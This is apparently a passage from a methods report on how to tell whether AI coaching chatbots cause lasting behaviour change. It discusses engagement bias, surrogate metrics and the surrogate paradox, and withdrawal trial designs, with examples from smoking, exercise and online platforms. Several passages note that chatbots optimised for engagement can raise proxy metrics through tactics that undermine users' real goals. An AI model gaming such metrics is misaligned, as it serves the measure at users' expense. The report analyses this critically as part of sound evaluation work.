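| Self-care chatbots, 10 days | Intention to use an online programme | 0.59 on day 11 | 0.13 on day 21 | Yes, about four days earlier |

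The smoking result is the only one of the three that clearly measures behaviour. The review describes each effect as a comparison with a measurement at nine weeks rather than with a control group, so the smoking result is weaker evidence of lasting change than it appears. The programme also included visits to a doctor, so the effects can't be attributed to the chatbot alone. The review reports large effects at 12 and 24 weeks, but the programme lasted 24 weeks, so only the 52-week result shows what happened afterwards.

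The negative figures for eating disorders mean fewer symptoms than in the control group. The effect halved between the two follow-ups and was no longer statistically significant at the second. Here too, the chatbot was only part of the programme.

In the self-care trial, 22% of the initial effect on intention remained. Participants reported how likely they were to use an online well-being programme in the coming week, so the trial measured intention to use a product more than intention to sleep better or exercise. About half of the initial effect came from a fall in intention in the waiting group, perhaps because people grew tired of waiting for a programme they had signed up for.

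Participants also reported on self-care itself, such as exercising and eating well. The difference between the groups was 0.26 standard deviations after ten days, just short of statistical significance, and 0.08 at follow-up. Tong and colleagues call this the one-month follow-up, but their procedure puts it on day 21. Participants could reopen the chatbots they had completed until day 17, so they had been without them for only about four days. By follow-up, 27% of the chatbot group had dropped out, compared with 9% of the waiting group, and people with more symptoms of depression and anxiety were more likely to leave. This uneven dropout makes even the small remaining differences hard to interpret.

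### Coaches built on large language models

Most of this evidence comes from studies of older technology. The review by Fu and colleagues covers work published before March 2024, and many of the chatbots in it ran on platforms such as Google Dialogflow. Coaches based on LLMs can respond much more flexibly, so they may have larger effects, but their developers have often tested other things before testing for such effects.

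Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025), in *New Doc on the Block*, reviewed 15 studies of AI systems that use motivational interviewing, the counselling method behind change talk. Four of the systems used LLMs. Only three of the 15 were randomised trials, all on smoking. The outcomes the review lists for these trials include motivation and intention to quit, but not whether participants quit. Across all 15 studies, three reported a substantial change in behaviour.

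More trials have appeared since. *Engagement-Supportive Mechanisms in Stress-Focused Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Maminimini, Piffer and Gabrielli, 2026) reviews 32 studies of digital tools for stress, including research up to August 2026. Just over half were randomised or micro-randomised trials. But for many of the AI systems, the evidence mainly showed that people could and would use them, rather than that they worked better than an alternative.

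The Bloom trial and the six-week study of empathetic coaches measured physical activity by counting steps, but only while the coaching was running. Both were also too small to detect the modest effects that Zeng and colleagues found for digital programmes in general.

### Do engaged users change more?

A programme's most engaged users usually do better than its other users, a pattern Fu and colleagues found in most of the studies that examined it. Developers often point to these users when average results are weak, but the pattern can appear even when a programme has no effect.

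Suppose 1,000 smokers join a programme that has no effect on smoking. Half are highly motivated, so 30% of this group will quit smoking anyway and 80% will stay engaged with the programme. Of the less motivated half, 10% will quit smoking and 20% will stay engaged.

| | Engaged users | Engaged users who quit | Other users | Other users who quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 motivated people | 400 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
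| 500 less motivated people | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 130 (26%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

Engaged users quit almost twice as often as the others, although the programme has helped nobody. This is selection bias, since most engaged users were already more likely to quit. A randomised trial would find no effect because 20% would quit with or without the programme.

Comparing people with equal motivation would remove the bias, since 30% of the motivated people quit whether or not they were engaged. But researchers can't observe motivation directly. Suppose they ask people about it, and the answers classify 80% of each half correctly. Among those who appear motivated, 29% of engaged users quit, compared with 20% of unengaged users. Among those who appear less motivated, 20% of engaged users and 11% of unengaged users quit. The gap shrinks only from 12 percentage points to about 9, so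 a useless programme could still appear to have a large benefit after researchers control for motivation.

### Engagement in a smoking programme

In a Hong Kong study, *Engagement With a Mobile Chat-Based Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Li, Luk and colleagues (2024) analysed 624 smokers who could chat with a human counsellor on their phones for three months. The counsellors sent each person 19 messages, and the researchers grouped people by how they replied over time. The quit rates come from breath and saliva tests.

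| Engagement | People | Intended at the start to quit within 30 days | Had quit at 3 months | Had quit at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 447 | 28.7% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Fell rapidly | 86 | 48.8% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Fell gradually | 58 | 68.4% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| High | 33 | 63.6% | 33.3% | 24.2% |

At six months, highly engaged people were 6.8 times as likely to have quit as people with low engagement. But before receiving any chat support, they had already been more than twice as likely to plan to quit soon. Adjusting for this and other differences reduced the ratio to 5.0. As in the invented example, this adjustment probably removes only part of the bias.

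How the study counted quitters may also have widened the gap. People who could not be reached counted as smokers, and people with low engagement were harder to reach. Leaving out those who could not be reached gave a similar result, but people still had to take a test to count as quitters. Of those who said at six months that they had quit, tests confirmed 44% in the low-engagement group and 67% in the high-engagement group. The rest failed the test or didn't take it. People who answer a counsellor's messages may be more willing to attend a test. Relapse could also reduce engagement, if people who start smoking again are embarrassed and stop replying.

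This programme worked, unlike the one in the invented example. The original trial randomly assigned places around the city to offer either chat support or only brief advice. According to Li and colleagues, the chat support multiplied the odds of quitting by 1.95 at three months and by 1.68 at six. About 8.0% and 8.5% of the chat group had quit at those times, which implies roughly 4.3% and 5.2% in the control group. The effect was about 3.7 percentage points when the support ended and 3.3 points three months later, a persistence ratio of nearly 0.9. The result is encouraging for a behaviour as hard to change as smoking, though the estimates are rough and the counsellors were human.

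These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the gap between engaged and unengaged people is due to selection. The three more engaged groups made up 28% of the participants, and 21% of them had quit at six months. If the support did nothing for people with low engagement, the whole effect of 3.3 points must come from this 28%, which means the support raised their quit rate by about 11.5 points. Without it, about 9% of them would have quit, compared with 3.6% of people with low engagement, so a third of the gap would have existed anyway. If the support also helped some people who seldom replied, selection explains more of the gap.

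Li and colleagues suggest that getting the least engaged people to take part could greatly increase the programme's benefit. It might, but those people were also less interested in quitting. Paying them to reply would raise engagement without necessarily making them want to stop smoking.

A trial of a chatbot for quitting smoking, included in the review by Fu and colleagues, provides similar evidence. People who made more than four contacts and spent over 30 minutes quit more often than people with less contact, both in the chatbot group and in the comparison group, which received usual care from health workers. The gap was larger with the chatbot, but its presence in both groups suggests that keen quitters seek out whatever help is available.

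### Enough engagement

Engagement still matters, because a coach can't help someone who never opens it, and learning to handle a craving may take several sessions. In 2016 Lucy Yardley and colleagues proposed the term "effective engagement" for enough engagement to achieve the intended result. That amount depends on the person and the behaviour. Once someone has learned what she needs, using the coach less is no longer a problem, and stopping may be a sign of success.

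Some of the evidence fits this idea. In the Danish trial, people completed only about four of the 17 modules on average, but they still filled fewer prescriptions than the control group. The smokers who gradually replied less were doing at least as well after six months as those who replied throughout. In the high-engagement group, the quit rate fell from 33.3% to 24.2% after the support ended, and Li and colleagues speculate that these people had come to rely on it. However, this was a difference of only three people, from 11 quitters to 8.

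Fu and colleagues also describe a study of a stress chatbot in which stress fell by 0.60 standard deviations among "efficient" users, compared with 0.25 among typical users. The efficient users used the chatbot less but felt a stronger bond with it. Nobody randomly assigned people to be efficient users, so this comparison has the same weakness as the claim that heavy users do better. People whose stress was falling for other reasons may have felt more warmly towards the chatbot and needed it less.

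The idea of enough engagement can also become circular. If a developer calls engagement sufficient only when the person has changed, the developer can attribute every failure to too little use, and no result could count against the programme. To avoid this, the developer has to say in advance how much use should be enough, such as four sessions, and then check whether getting more people to that level produces more change.

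Retention figures can't distinguish people who leave after quitting smoking from people who leave after giving up the attempt, because both count as lost users. Asking people why they are leaving would help to tell the two groups apart, as long as someone also checks a few months later whether those who had quit smoking are still not smoking.

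## Predicting long-term effects from short-term metrics

Checking on former users takes months, and companies seldom wait that long before choosing between two versions of a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Companies therefore look for a surrogate, a short-term measure that can stand in for a long-term outcome not yet observed.

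Medical researchers also have to wait years to measure long-term outcomes. In one type of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but about six for 20% to relapse or die. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that using relapse or death as the outcome, instead of death alone, could halve the time before researchers can analyse a trial.

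### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once the surrogate is known, the treatment should tell us nothing more about the long-term outcome. For averages, this means:

E[Y | W, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

Here Y is the long-term outcome, W is the treatment, S is the surrogate and X is what we knew about the person beforehand. The left side is the average of Y among people with the same W, S and X, and the right side is the average among people with the same S and X, whatever their W.

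Suppose a coaching company uses weekly minutes in its app as a surrogate for weekly exercise a year later. Two users with similar backgrounds both spend 30 minutes a week in the app, one with the old version and one with the new. If the surrogate is valid, people like them should exercise the same amount on average a year later, whichever version they used.

Suppose one user spends 30 minutes in the old version of an exercise app, and a second user spends 30 minutes in the new version. They may not exercise the same amount, even if the new version affects exercise only through time in the app. If it adds 10 minutes to everyone's use, the second user would have spent only 20 minutes in the old version. She is probably less keen than the first user, so she will probably exercise less. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an algebraic example of this problem, in which an unmeasured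 trait raises both the surrogate and the outcome.

### The surrogate index

A single measure rarely captures everything that matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction:

1. Find past data that include the short-term measures and the long-term outcome. These data need not record who received which treatment.
2. Use them to estimate g(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term results and backgrounds. This function is the surrogate index.
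3. Run a new experiment and measure S.
4. Calculate g(S, X) for each participant and compare the averages:

predicted effect = average g(S, X) with the new version − average g(S, X) with the old version

If g is a straight line with a single surrogate, the predicted effect is its slope multiplied by the effect on S.

For the prediction to be right on average, the groups in the new experiment must first be alike apart from the treatment, at least once the analysis accounts for X. Random assignment ensures this. But an adaptive system may learn to have its longest conversations with people who already respond well. Comparing those people with everyone else would then mix the effect of the conversations with differences that existed before them.

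The surrogates must also meet Prentice's criterion, which requires that the long-term outcome not depend on the treatment once the surrogates are known. A system trained to increase recorded minutes can violate this criterion, because it may adopt tactics that increase the minutes but also affect exercise in ways the minutes don't capture.

Finally, the relationship between S, X and Y must be the same in the past data and the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. In their example, past advertisements were informative, so people who clicked were often interested in buying. Clickbait gets clicks from people who have no such interest, so the old relationship no longer holds. Similarly, users may once have spent 30 minutes with a coach planning walks, but after the coach is trained to increase minutes, they may spend that time on small talk. The correlation between Love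 reactions and retention at Meta has the same weakness, since training an assistant to get more Love reactions can change how well they predict retention.

Measuring more short-term outcomes can help. Someone who clicks on an advertisement and then spends time on the seller's website is more likely to be interested than someone who only clicks. But Athey and colleagues also prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications when no dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome, so a company in that position can't use its data to find out whether the index is valid.

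### The surrogate paradox

Suppose that, in past data, people who spent 10 more minutes a week in the coaching app also did 6 more minutes of exercise. The slope is 0.6, so the index predicts that a version adding 10 minutes of use will add 6 minutes of exercise. Suppose also that the extra time in the app causes the extra exercise.

The new version's prompts also praise people for very small efforts. Some users feel they have done enough and skip exercise they would otherwise have done, which costs an average of 8 minutes a week. The true effect is:

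0.6 × 10 − 8 = −2 minutes

The new version improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate increases exercise, but the new version reduces exercise. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. These findings are consistent because the treatment affects the outcome by two routes and the surrogate captures only one of them. A larger experiment would still give the wrong answer of 6 minutes, only with greater precision.

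The index would still mislead the company if the side effect were smaller. If the praise reduced exercise by 3 minutes instead of 8, the new version would add 3 minutes of exercise overall, half of what the index predicts. The slope may also be too high, because keen exercisers may use the app more. If each extra minute in the app causes only 0.1 minutes of exercise, the version with the 8-minute side effect reduces exercise by 7 minutes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for cases like this, in which hidden differences between people distort the standard index.

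*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a medical example of the paradox. A drug was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

A surrogate can also make a good treatment look harmful, which could lead a company to reject it. In one of Chen's simulations, the treatment improved the outcome by 0.41, but the surrogate index predicted a loss of 0.09.

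Less dramatic errors can be hard to detect. Chen's check requires the long-term outcome for a random subset of participants. It uses these outcomes to correct the predictions, then compares the corrected estimate with the surrogate index. A large gap suggests a problem.

Chen applied the check to a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding most of the outcomes. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time, but the check detected a problem in only 11% of repeated random splits of the data. It did detect the problem in an advertising experiment with about 14 million users. Chen recommends using the corrected estimate as the main result when a random subset of outcomes is available, and treating a passed check as only weak evidence that the surrogate index is accurate.

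### Correlation across users and across experiments

The fact that heavy users exercise more can help a company predict which users will exercise. To decide which version to launch, it needs to know whether versions that increase use also increase exercise. Here are invented results from four experiments with the coach, each compared with the version before it:

| Change to the coach | Effect on weekly minutes in the app | Effect on weekly minutes of exercise |
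|---|---|---|
| Suggests walking routes | +4 | +5 |
| Adds small talk | +12 | 0 |
| Makes planning quicker | −3 | +4 |
| Awards badges for opening the app | +9 | −1 |

Within each of these experiments, people who use the app for 10 more minutes might still do 6 more minutes of exercise. But across the experiments, the correlation between the effect on app use and the effect on exercise is about −0.8. A company that chose features by minutes of app use would launch the small talk, which doesn't increase exercise, and reject the quicker planning, which does.

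Keenness can explain differences between users, but it cannot explain the effects in the table, because those come from randomised comparisons. Correlating these effects across experiments therefore tests whether a metric can be used to pick better versions. In the petition experiments, this kind of comparison showed little correlation between chatbots' effects on opinions and their effects on signing.

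In cancer trials, the two correlations can differ widely. Surgeons find no remaining invasive cancer in some patients who received drugs before surgery. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which this group had less than half the other patients' risk of relapse, progression or death at any given time. But a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no remaining invasive cancer barely predicted its effect on that risk. Across trials, differences in the first effect explained 3% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

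Relapse or death was a much better surrogate for death in the type of breast cancer mentioned earlier. Across eight trials, R² was 0.85, although this analysis left out one outlying trial.

Comparing experiments can also mislead, because chance differences between groups can affect both the surrogate and the outcome. If a few more keen exercisers happen to be in the group with the new version, that group will show more use and more exercise, even if the version does nothing. Across many small experiments, these chance differences can produce a strong correlation between the two measured effects even when both true effects are zero. One of several remedies Sigerson and colleagues suggest is to split each experiment randomly in half, then measure the effect on the surrogate in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so they no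 longer create a false correlation.

Even a real correlation across past experiments may not hold in the next one. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression can weaken the link, because patients whose cancer progresses early may still live longer.

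A technology company may design the new treatment to raise the surrogate itself. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and day 60. If it starts sending a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement will rise, but the company can no longer use the old link to predict day-60 engagement. Reinforcement learning makes this problem more likely because it searches for whatever raises the surrogate, including tactics that no earlier experiment tried.

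### Where surrogates have worked

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, 5,445 people were randomly assigned to the programme or a control group, and researchers had nine years of data on their employment. Over that time, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

The index predicts employment over the nine years from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, based on data from 13,725 people at three other sites. It predicted an effect of 6.1 points using only the first 18 months of results from Riverside. Assuming that the average effect over those 18 months would continue gave 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because the effect later faded.

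This is an encouraging result for an outcome that matters outside any product. But from the first three months of data alone, the index predicted an effect of 1.1 points. The researchers could tell that 18 months was enough only because they already had the long-term results. A small but statistically significant difference between Riverside and the other sites also remained after accounting for the surrogates. Without the assumption that the surrogates captured the whole effect, the 18-month data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

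Netflix has tested the method on many more experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 new versions of its personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days, then compared the conclusions from these predictions with those from the full 63 days of data.

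According to the paper, the two methods reached the same conclusion about 95% of the time. A rule that called every version inconclusive would have agreed with the 63-day results 79% of the time, because 79% of those results were not statistically significant. The index called 86.5% of versions inconclusive, which is 7.5 points more. Agreement therefore can't have exceeded 92.5%, so at least one of the reported figures must be slightly wrong.

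Of the versions that Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% also had a significant benefit over 63 days. It would have launched 65% of all the versions with such a benefit, and none that were significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good versions is acceptable because two-week tests could let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments, and it would need only about 53% more experiments to make up for the versions it missed.

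This was a fairly easy prediction because the first 14 days were part of the 63-day average, and both figures measured the same thing while the new algorithm was still running. The test doesn't show whether Netflix use predicts anything else in people's lives.

Netflix has since used past experiments to choose between surrogates. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimated how much the company's main long-term metric would have gained if Netflix had used different surrogates to make decisions in 123 earlier tests. The researchers picked tests similar to those they expected to run in future. Netflix adopted a new surrogate based on the estimates.

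Surrogates can also help a company decide whom to treat. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), predictions of a treatment's effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the actual results after the first month. Choosing whom to treat by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study had little statistical power to distinguish a policy based on the surrogate index from one based on actual long-term revenue.

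### Where the effect changed sign

Search advertising at Google provides an early example of a short-term gain that became a loss. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people's willingness to interact with ads changed with experience. Showing more ads raises revenue at first but lowers their average quality. People then learn to ignore them, and the company eventually earns less. According to the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Google halved advertising on mobile devices because of this work.

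*Focus on the Long-Term* describes a model that uses short-term metrics to predict the long-term effect. The quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked, including their relevance and the quality of the page they linked to, drove people's learning. Revenue in the first weeks predicted the long-term effect poorly by itself, but it was more useful alongside measures of what users were learning.

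Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought such reversals were rare. Microsoft, for example, had reported in 2012 that it could not find a single experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. The workshop also concluded that complicated indices often do little better than the short-term version of the long-term metric itself. But the participants named some kinds of change that are more likely to reverse, including changes to the quality or relevance of content. Sigerson and colleagues give these examples:

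| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook weakened its ranking penalties for clickbait and other poor content | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
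| Bing made its search results worse | People worked harder to refine their searches | People came back less often |

Reversals may be more common in chatbot experiments than in the average product experiment, because tuning a chatbot for engagement also changes the content it produces. The evidence that reversals are rare is also incomplete, because companies usually stop experiments early when the results are very bad, so long experiments include few of the worst ideas.

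An effect can also keep its sign but shrink or grow a lot over time. At Pinterest, a badge raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after launch but by only 2.5% in the long run. On social media, a ranking change's effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test would capture only about 15% of it.

The experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from differences between users. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods based on ordinary user data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, some with the wrong sign. But few companies have run enough long experiments to learn a surrogate from them.

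### Predicting behaviour after withdrawal

The companies that tested surrogates measured use or revenue, mostly while people still had the product. A surrogate for lasting change has to predict what people do once they no longer have the system, and data from people who still have it can be badly misleading.

In the simple habit model described earlier, about three-quarters of the gain from 20 weeks of coaching disappeared as soon as the company withdrew the coach. An index based on past users who kept the coach would instead predict that the gain would continue and grow slightly. The past data would be accurate, but only for people who were still receiving prompts.

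Past data from people who lost access to adaptive persuasion would be better, but one such experiment would not be enough. The student gym programmes run by Charness and Gneezy and by Acland and Levy had the same immediate effect on visits, but more than twice as much of that effect lasted in Charness and Gneezy's programme. An index that used only the immediate effect would have predicted the same lasting effect for both.

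A more promising surrogate might be how much people walk on days when the coach happens to send no prompts, since this is closer to how much they will walk without the coach. It could still fail, because a user who expects a message tomorrow may behave differently from one who knows the coach has gone. To test this, researchers would have to compare the surrogate's predictions with people's behaviour after the coach is withdrawn, in several experiments.

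## Trial designs that separate engagement from lasting change

Researchers can find out what people do without a persuasive chatbot by taking it away from a random half of its users. If they also randomise at the start who gets a chatbot that adapts its persuasion to each person and who gets one that doesn't, the same trial can show whether the adaptation made a difference.

### A two-stage withdrawal trial

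A trial of an adaptive chatbot that encourages walking could run like this:

1. Recruit adults who want to walk more and ask each of them what they hope to achieve. For two weeks they wear a step counter with a blank display, because a visible count can itself encourage walking.
2. Randomise them to one of three chatbots. The adaptive coach adjusts its arguments and reminders to each person. The fixed coach uses the same underlying model and sends as many reminders, but follows one plan for everybody. The control chatbot talks about cooking just as often and never mentions exercise.
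3. After eight weeks, randomise each group again. Half of the people keep their chatbot, and the other half lose it along with its reminders and saved plans.
4. Record everyone's steps with the same device for another six months.

The second randomisation has to include people who stopped opening their chatbot in the second week. If it covered only active users, the later comparisons would leave out anyone who stopped because of the chatbot.

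Here are invented results, in average steps a day:

| | Week 8 | Six months later, chatbot kept | Six months later, chatbot withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive coach | 7,000 | 6,900 | 6,450 |
| Fixed coach | 6,700 | 6,600 | 6,400 |
| Control chatbot | 6,100 | 6,250 | 6,200 |

Each question about the coach needs a different comparison:

| Question | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Did the coaching work while it ran? | Adaptive and control, week 8 | 900 steps |
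| Did adaptation help while it ran? | Adaptive and fixed, week 8 | 300 steps |
| What does continued prompting add? | Adaptive kept and adaptive withdrawn, six months later | 450 steps |
| Did the coaching cause lasting change? | Adaptive withdrawn and control withdrawn, six months later | 250 steps |
| Did adaptation add to the lasting change? | Adaptive withdrawn and fixed withdrawn, six months later | 50 steps |

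The persistence ratio is 250 / 900, or 0.28, for the coaching as a whole and 50 / 300, or 0.17, for adaptation. Adaptation adds 300 steps a day while people keep the coach, but hardly anything afterwards. The control group also walks 50 steps more with its chatbot than without it, perhaps because the chats remind people that they are in a walking study. About 400 of the 450 steps from continued prompting are therefore due to the coaching itself.

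Comparing the two coaches measures the effect of adaptation only if they are otherwise alike. *Tailored to you* made this kind of comparison by including a chatbot that had no information about its users. If the adaptive coach also ran on a better model, the measured effect of adaptation would include the effect of the better model. The conversations need not be equally long, though, because if adaptation leads people to talk more, the extra talk is part of its effect.

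### Trials that have stopped a treatment

The energy study by Allcott and Rogers is the closest precedent. It had a control group and stopped sending reports to 36,000 randomly chosen households. The outcome was measured by electricity meters rather than surveys. Between 20% and 26% of households moved house during the study, but this share differed between the groups by at most about one percentage point. No group received a fixed version of the reports, so the study can't show whether personalising the feedback mattered.

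At Google, Hohnhold and colleagues used a milder form of withdrawal, which they call a post-period. Two groups of users saw different advertising for up to several months, and then both got the same service, so any remaining difference in how they responded to ads came from their earlier experience. To measure this effect without waiting for the post-period, the researchers also gave the new version each day to a fresh random set of people who normally had the old one, and compared them with people who had used the new version all along. Both groups saw the same thing that day, so the difference between them measured the effect of longer exposure.

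In a post-period, researchers remove one feature but leave the rest of the product in place. For the walking coach, they would return everyone to the old version. This would show whether the new version had a lasting effect, but not whether coaching did.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, because a drug may slow the disease or only ease the symptoms while people take it. According to *Disease modification and Neuroprotection in neurodegenerative disorders*, if patients who stop a drug return to the level of untreated patients, the drug was probably only easing symptoms. *A review of clinical trial designs used to detect a disease-modifying effect* (McGhee, Ritchie and colleagues, 2016) covers 128 published and planned trials meant to distinguish the two effects. None was convincing, because of missing data and weak designs.

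Researchers testing chatbots could easily repeat a mistake from Parkinson's trials, where researchers often stopped the drug, saw no statistically significant decline, and concluded that it had slowed the disease. A small trial can easily miss a decline. To show lasting change, researchers need to directly compare people who lost access to a chatbot coach with people who never had one, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out no difference between the groups.

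McGhee and colleagues favour long follow-ups to check for a steadily widening gap between the groups. This design suits diseases that keep getting worse. People's walking usually doesn't decline as steadily, so a withdrawal design is more informative for testing a coach.

### Long-term holdout groups

Many online services have a long-running holdout group. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes this as a random set of users who never receive new features. Comparing them with other users can reveal effects that build up over years, such as growing irritation with reminders. But the other users still have the features, so the comparison measures the effect of years of continuous treatment rather than the effect that would remain if the features were removed.

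The treatment also keeps changing. Sigerson and colleagues call long-term holdouts the gold standard for measuring long-term effects, but note that the treated group often receives repeated updates. If a company starts a holdout in January and changes its coach 40 times by December, the result shows the combined effect of the changes but not which of them mattered.

Social features weaken the comparison further. Suppose users can challenge friends to a step contest, which works only if both people have the feature. With 10% of users in the holdout, about a tenth of other users' friends can't take part, so the measured effect shrinks.

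A holdout can include a good active control. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a Pinterest holdout in which one group sees no fresh content and the other loses the same amount of content chosen at random, so the difference between the groups is due to freshness rather than the amount of content. Showing fresh content had a negative effect at first, but a later gain in retention outweighed it. Retention is still a measure of behaviour inside the product.

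Long tests can also mislead if they follow only the people who stay, as Meta's measure of depth does. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) gives the example of a feature that benefits heavy users but drives away light ones, leaving the total value to the company unchanged. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (2016) that such biases can be larger than the true difference between versions. They also warn about browser cookies, which websites use to recognise returning visitors. Someone who deletes her cookies looks like a new user and may be assigned to the other group.

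### Staggered starts

When it would be unfair to deny anyone the coach, researchers can randomise when people get it. Suppose one group starts in January and another in March, and both are still using the coach in May. If the late starters have caught up by then, the extra two months seem to have had no lasting effect. If they are still behind, the early start may have had one.

*What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease* describes the corresponding patterns for drugs. If a drug only eases symptoms, late starters improve faster than early starters once they begin taking it, and catch up. If it only slows the disease, the early starters stay ahead, and both groups change at the same rate once everyone is taking it.

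Habits make these patterns harder to interpret, because the late starters are forming a habit too. In the simple habit model described earlier, people with 16 weeks of coaching walk only 1.1 minutes a day more than people with eight weeks. If the company shut the coach down, the 16-week group would initially keep 2.9 extra minutes a day. The staggered start would therefore capture less than half of the effect that remains just after coaching stops.

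Researchers can also stagger the start by place, launching the coach in a different town each month. The coach's effect may grow the longer people use it, or it may depend on the date, since a walking coach probably achieves more in May than in December. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) shows that assuming one of these patterns when the other is true can give an average effect with the wrong sign. The design also leaves no untreated town for comparison once the last town has started.

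### Sequential multiple assignment trials

A sequential multiple assignment trial randomises people at least twice, and the later randomisation often depends on how they responded to the first treatment. The two-stage withdrawal trial is one example, but most of the others have a different purpose. Egesa, Bonnett and colleagues (2025), in *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards*, found 80 sequential multiple assignment trials, including 45 that had published only their plans. In 62 of the 80, only people who had not responded to the first treatment were randomised again, while everyone was randomised again in just ten.

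The usual design helps researchers choose a next step, such as whether to phone someone who ignores reminders, whereas a micro-randomised trial tests individual prompts. The usual design can show lasting change only if some people get nothing in the second stage and the researchers keep measuring them.

The result also depends on what counts as a response. *Feasibility of the “LvL UP” trial*, a pilot study of digital lifestyle coaching in Singapore, classified people as non-responders if they completed fewer than six sessions in four weeks or rated the sessions below four out of five for usefulness. This rule identifies people who need more engagement, but someone who had changed her habits after three sessions would also count as a non-responder.

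Simoes, Proença and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Using a Smartphone App Combined With Behavior Change Techniques*, identified responders by behaviour instead. They fitted a trend line to each person's daily steps over the first six weeks of a walking app and counted those with a rising line as responders. 17 of the 31 people met this definition, but chance alone would have given about half of them a rising line even if nobody's walking had really changed.

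After 12 weeks, the researchers stopped sending messages but encouraged people to keep the app. By week 24, the group that began with the app and messages averaged about 2,100 more steps a day than at the start. That gain is large, but it is relative to the group's own starting level, the whole trial had only 53 participants, and the app was still available.

### Encouragement to use a product

If a coach is already free to everyone, researchers can't stop people in the comparison group from using it. They can instead randomise an encouragement, such as an invitation or a discount. Suppose 40% of the people they invite use the coach, compared with 10% of the others, and the invited group walks 60 steps more on average. The effect on people who used the coach because of the invitation is then:

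60 / (0.40 − 0.10) = 200 steps

Velez and colleagues made the same adjustment for people whom the covert persuasion never reached, and it needs the same assumptions here. If the invitation itself prompted a few people to go for a walk without the coach, 200 would be too high.

The method doesn't estimate the coach's effect on people who would use it without an invitation or who would never use it. It also needs a large sample. The invitation changes use for only 30% of people, which shrinks the effect to be detected to 30% of its full size, so the trial needs about 11 times as many participants as it would if the invitation changed everyone's use. If people are still using the coach at follow-up, the result doesn't show whether the change would last after they stop.

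### Outcomes outside the product

The step counter should be separate from the coach, because otherwise withdrawing the coach would also end the measurements. Simoes and colleagues, for example, had people wear a separate motion sensor for a week at each assessment. Trials also need to report exactly what people could still use afterwards, as Zeng and colleagues recommend.

Recruitment affects the result too. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments can contain too many very active users and miss anyone who doesn't open the product during the test. A company should draw participants from everyone the coach is meant for, rather than from whoever is online that week.

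Step counts alone can't show whether people are still making the choice to walk or walk because of an earlier one, such as getting a dog. Giving people a new decision at follow-up can help to separate these cases. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did this by giving past participants another £1 and asking how much they would donate. In the walking trial, researchers could offer everyone the same choice between a taxi home from the final appointment and the fare in cash. The person making the offer should not know who had the coach.

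Researchers should also register measurement times in advance, for example one, three and six months after withdrawal, and specify which one will provide the main result. Six months of daily step counts allow 26 weekly comparisons, and a researcher free to choose among them could probably find a flattering one. Researchers should carry out the follow-up even if the first result is disappointing. If only trials with large early effects are followed up, the persistence ratios will look too low, as with the best programme in the gym megastudy.

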